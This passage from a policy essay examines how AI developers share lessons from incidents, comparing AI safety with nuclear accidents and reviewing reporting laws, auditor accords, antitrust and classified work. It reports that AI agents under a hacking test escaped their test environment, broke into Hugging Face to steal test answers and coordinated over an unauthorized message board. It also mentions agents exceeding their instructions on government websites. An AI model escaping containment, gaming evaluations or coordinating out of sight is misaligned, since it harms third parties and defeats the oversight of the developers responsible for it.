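The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is a real-world test of these channels. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). The models were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to the news site The Decoder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the models used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorized, to coordinate the attack over several days.

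OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face within about two weeks of 13 July, the end of the period that METR mainly studied. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as two outside research groups. That was 44 days after 13 July. Los Alamos took slightly longer, 52 days, to distribute its report on the fatal accident of December 1958. Forlini noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

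The law contributed less. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the hack, which Bastians and Herbosch consider reportable under EU rules, though they warn that future incidents may not be. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

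A lower threshold would have drawbacks. The 2025 California report warned that "adverse events" are hard to define and that governments may lack the staff to monitor reports, according to a summary by Inside Global Tech (2025). Even so, *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

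Other developers learned about the hack in some detail after six weeks, mostly because OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, since the victim was another company that could have spoken first. Nobody outside the company would be able to reveal the leaked tests.

### Auditors and the White House accord

An outside auditor can look for errors that a company would not report. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord under which an independent auditor will assess each company's internal controls and a committee of the company's board will evaluate the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

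The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| By the end of | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Its own safety monitoring team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | Basic internal rules for those safeguards and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

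Stan points out that the audits themselves have no date. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

An auditor who could read training records might learn everything about the leaked tests. Under the accord, however, the auditor's findings go to the board of the company that made the mistake, and that company already knows about it. The findings would help other developers only if the same firm audited several of them and its staff asked each client about problems they had seen elsewhere. Strict confidentiality clauses could prevent even that, so whether lessons spread depends partly on the contracts that companies sign this December.

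METR already works somewhat like a shared investigator. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organization spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the hack, and METR has also examined evidence inside Anthropic. METR wants companies to log every case where an agent clearly violates its developer's intentions, and to let outsiders investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of such cases across all the major companies. These logs would be more useful if they also covered mistakes like the leaked tests, which developers catch before a model misbehaves.

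Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. They can be frank because NASA has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI would have trouble hiding its sources. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an unusual detail could reveal which one had made the mistake.

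### Lawsuits and antitrust

In California, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can receive a company's incident reports and also sue the company. He is one of two officials whom SB 53 allows to share the reports. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and followed it with a subpoena. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. He sued even though the hack was too minor for the state to require a report.

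OpenAI also faces a class action over the hack. These cases may be justified, and the threat of them gives companies a reason to prevent further incidents, but it also gives them a reason to stay quiet about errors that nobody else has noticed. The European Commission tries to reduce the fear of legal action by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court elsewhere could still use the facts in it.

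Antitrust law hinders the sharing of safety lessons less than many people assume. It targets agreements that restrict competition, such as by fixing prices or limiting output. Advising a rival to search its training data does neither. An agreement among all developers to stop training until they had searched their data would be riskier, because it would limit what they produce. In 2014, the two US federal antitrust agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyberthreats without much legal risk if they did so carefully.

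The current dispute over cooperation between AI developers is mostly about slowing AI development. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

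Altman's position is enough for a case like the leaked tests, and Amodei's request makes more sense for a joint pause. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance could help a good deal, because a cautious lawyer who is unsure what the law allows will tell engineers to say nothing.

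### If the developer's work is classified

If the developer had instead trained the same model for an intelligence agency in a secret project, only the project's staff, the agency, and perhaps its inspector general and a few members of Congress could read about the leaked tests. Engineers on another secret project might be barred even with the same level of security clearance, because compartmentalization would limit them to their own project's secrets, as it did at Mayak.

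Most of the other channels would close too. The company could not publish the error or tell the Frontier Model Forum, and only an auditor with clearance could look at the project. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. SB 53 lets companies remove information from their public documents to protect national security.

Some officials could see both secret and commercial projects. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the White House accord, so he could in principle notice the same error in both kinds of project. But none of the accord's five commitments involves passing lessons from one company to another. A 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security set rules for the government's own use of AI. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a summary in the AGORA database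 of AI policy documents, describes the memorandum as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies.

The lesson of the leaked tests would be easy to share without revealing the secret. A warning to search the training data reveals nothing about the agency, the model's purpose or its abilities. The details that make the warning convincing are also harmless. Suppose an automatic program had copied the transcripts from a shared storage system, and the engineer became suspicious when the model did much worse on reworded questions. Another developer could look for both signs without knowing what the model was for.

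Other lessons would be harder to release. If the tests measured how well the model could break into one type of foreign computer system, describing them would reveal the target. An official could omit the tests and still explain how the transcripts leaked. Removing too much would make the warning useless, though. "Check the quality of your data" would be safe to publish, but it would help other developers as little as the unexplained 15-rod limit helped the operators at Chernobyl.

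American nuclear weapons work provides a precedent. Los Alamos designed bombs, yet it published a detailed account of its fatal 1958 accident. The first *Nuclear Safety Guide* was classified at first but was made public within about a year. In both cases, people who understood the secret work wrote something that others could use.

A classified AI project would need somebody with that job and the authority to release the result. Otherwise the decision falls to officials who gain nothing from publishing and could get into trouble for revealing too much. They may also belong to the organization that made the mistake. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide an error or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly enforce such a rule when they don't know the error exists.

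### Where the comparison with Mayak holds

In both the Soviet nuclear industry and AI development, information moves up a hierarchy more easily than across to peers. The Soviet ministry and the Obninsk institute probably knew more about the accidents than neighboring plants did. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the White House accord send information to officials or boards, but none of them requires anyone to turn it into a warning for other developers.

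People inside an organization can also have the information and not act on it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack, while executives were pushing for faster testing. If so, a warning from a competitor might not have made much difference. Mayak and Los Alamos likewise kept using wide vessels after they knew the remedy.

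### Where it fails

Physicists understood what made a solution critical, and a narrow pipe kept it from going critical even if the workers' figures were wrong. AI developers have no general remedy like that, though they can find remedies for some particular errors. For example, a company could store its safety tests on a system that its training software cannot read, which would keep the tests out of training even if somebody mislabeled a file. But a model might still learn to recognize tests in other ways, perhaps because they look artificial.

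AI failures can also be harder to notice. A chain reaction produced heat, gas and radiation, and was hard to miss once Mayak had installed alarms. The leaked tests would raise scores, which looks like success. Similarly, uranium built up at Mayak before the 1957 accident even though every batch could pass its check. A developer can't report a failure it doesn't know about, even if the law requires it to.

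A lesson about uranium-235 also applied everywhere, because the material behaves the same way in Siberia and Rhode Island. But two AI models with different training may respond differently to the same mistake, so a developer may have to repeat a competitor's experiment before relying on the result. Some failures seem to be common to several developers. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all reported by the end of September. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models to review cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions while using federal government websites.

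Some AI lessons could help an attacker, whereas the safe width of a pipe was of little use to anyone who wanted to cause harm. If a developer found a working method for getting around safeguards, it could privately tell the companies affected. Developers could publish other lessons, including those from the leaked tests and most ordinary training mistakes.

The biggest difference may be that AI staff can change jobs. Secrecy rules kept Mayak's staff in a closed town and restricted their travel. By contrast, several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California emergency office that receives incident reports. California does not enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who had found the leaked tests could join another company and search its training data in the first week, without revealing anything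 about the old employer's model.

This route is fast, but it depends on who happens to move where. It also works less well for people who want to speak publicly. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Staff who left a classified project would still have to keep its details secret. They could apply what they had learned in a new job, but they might not be allowed to explain their reasons.
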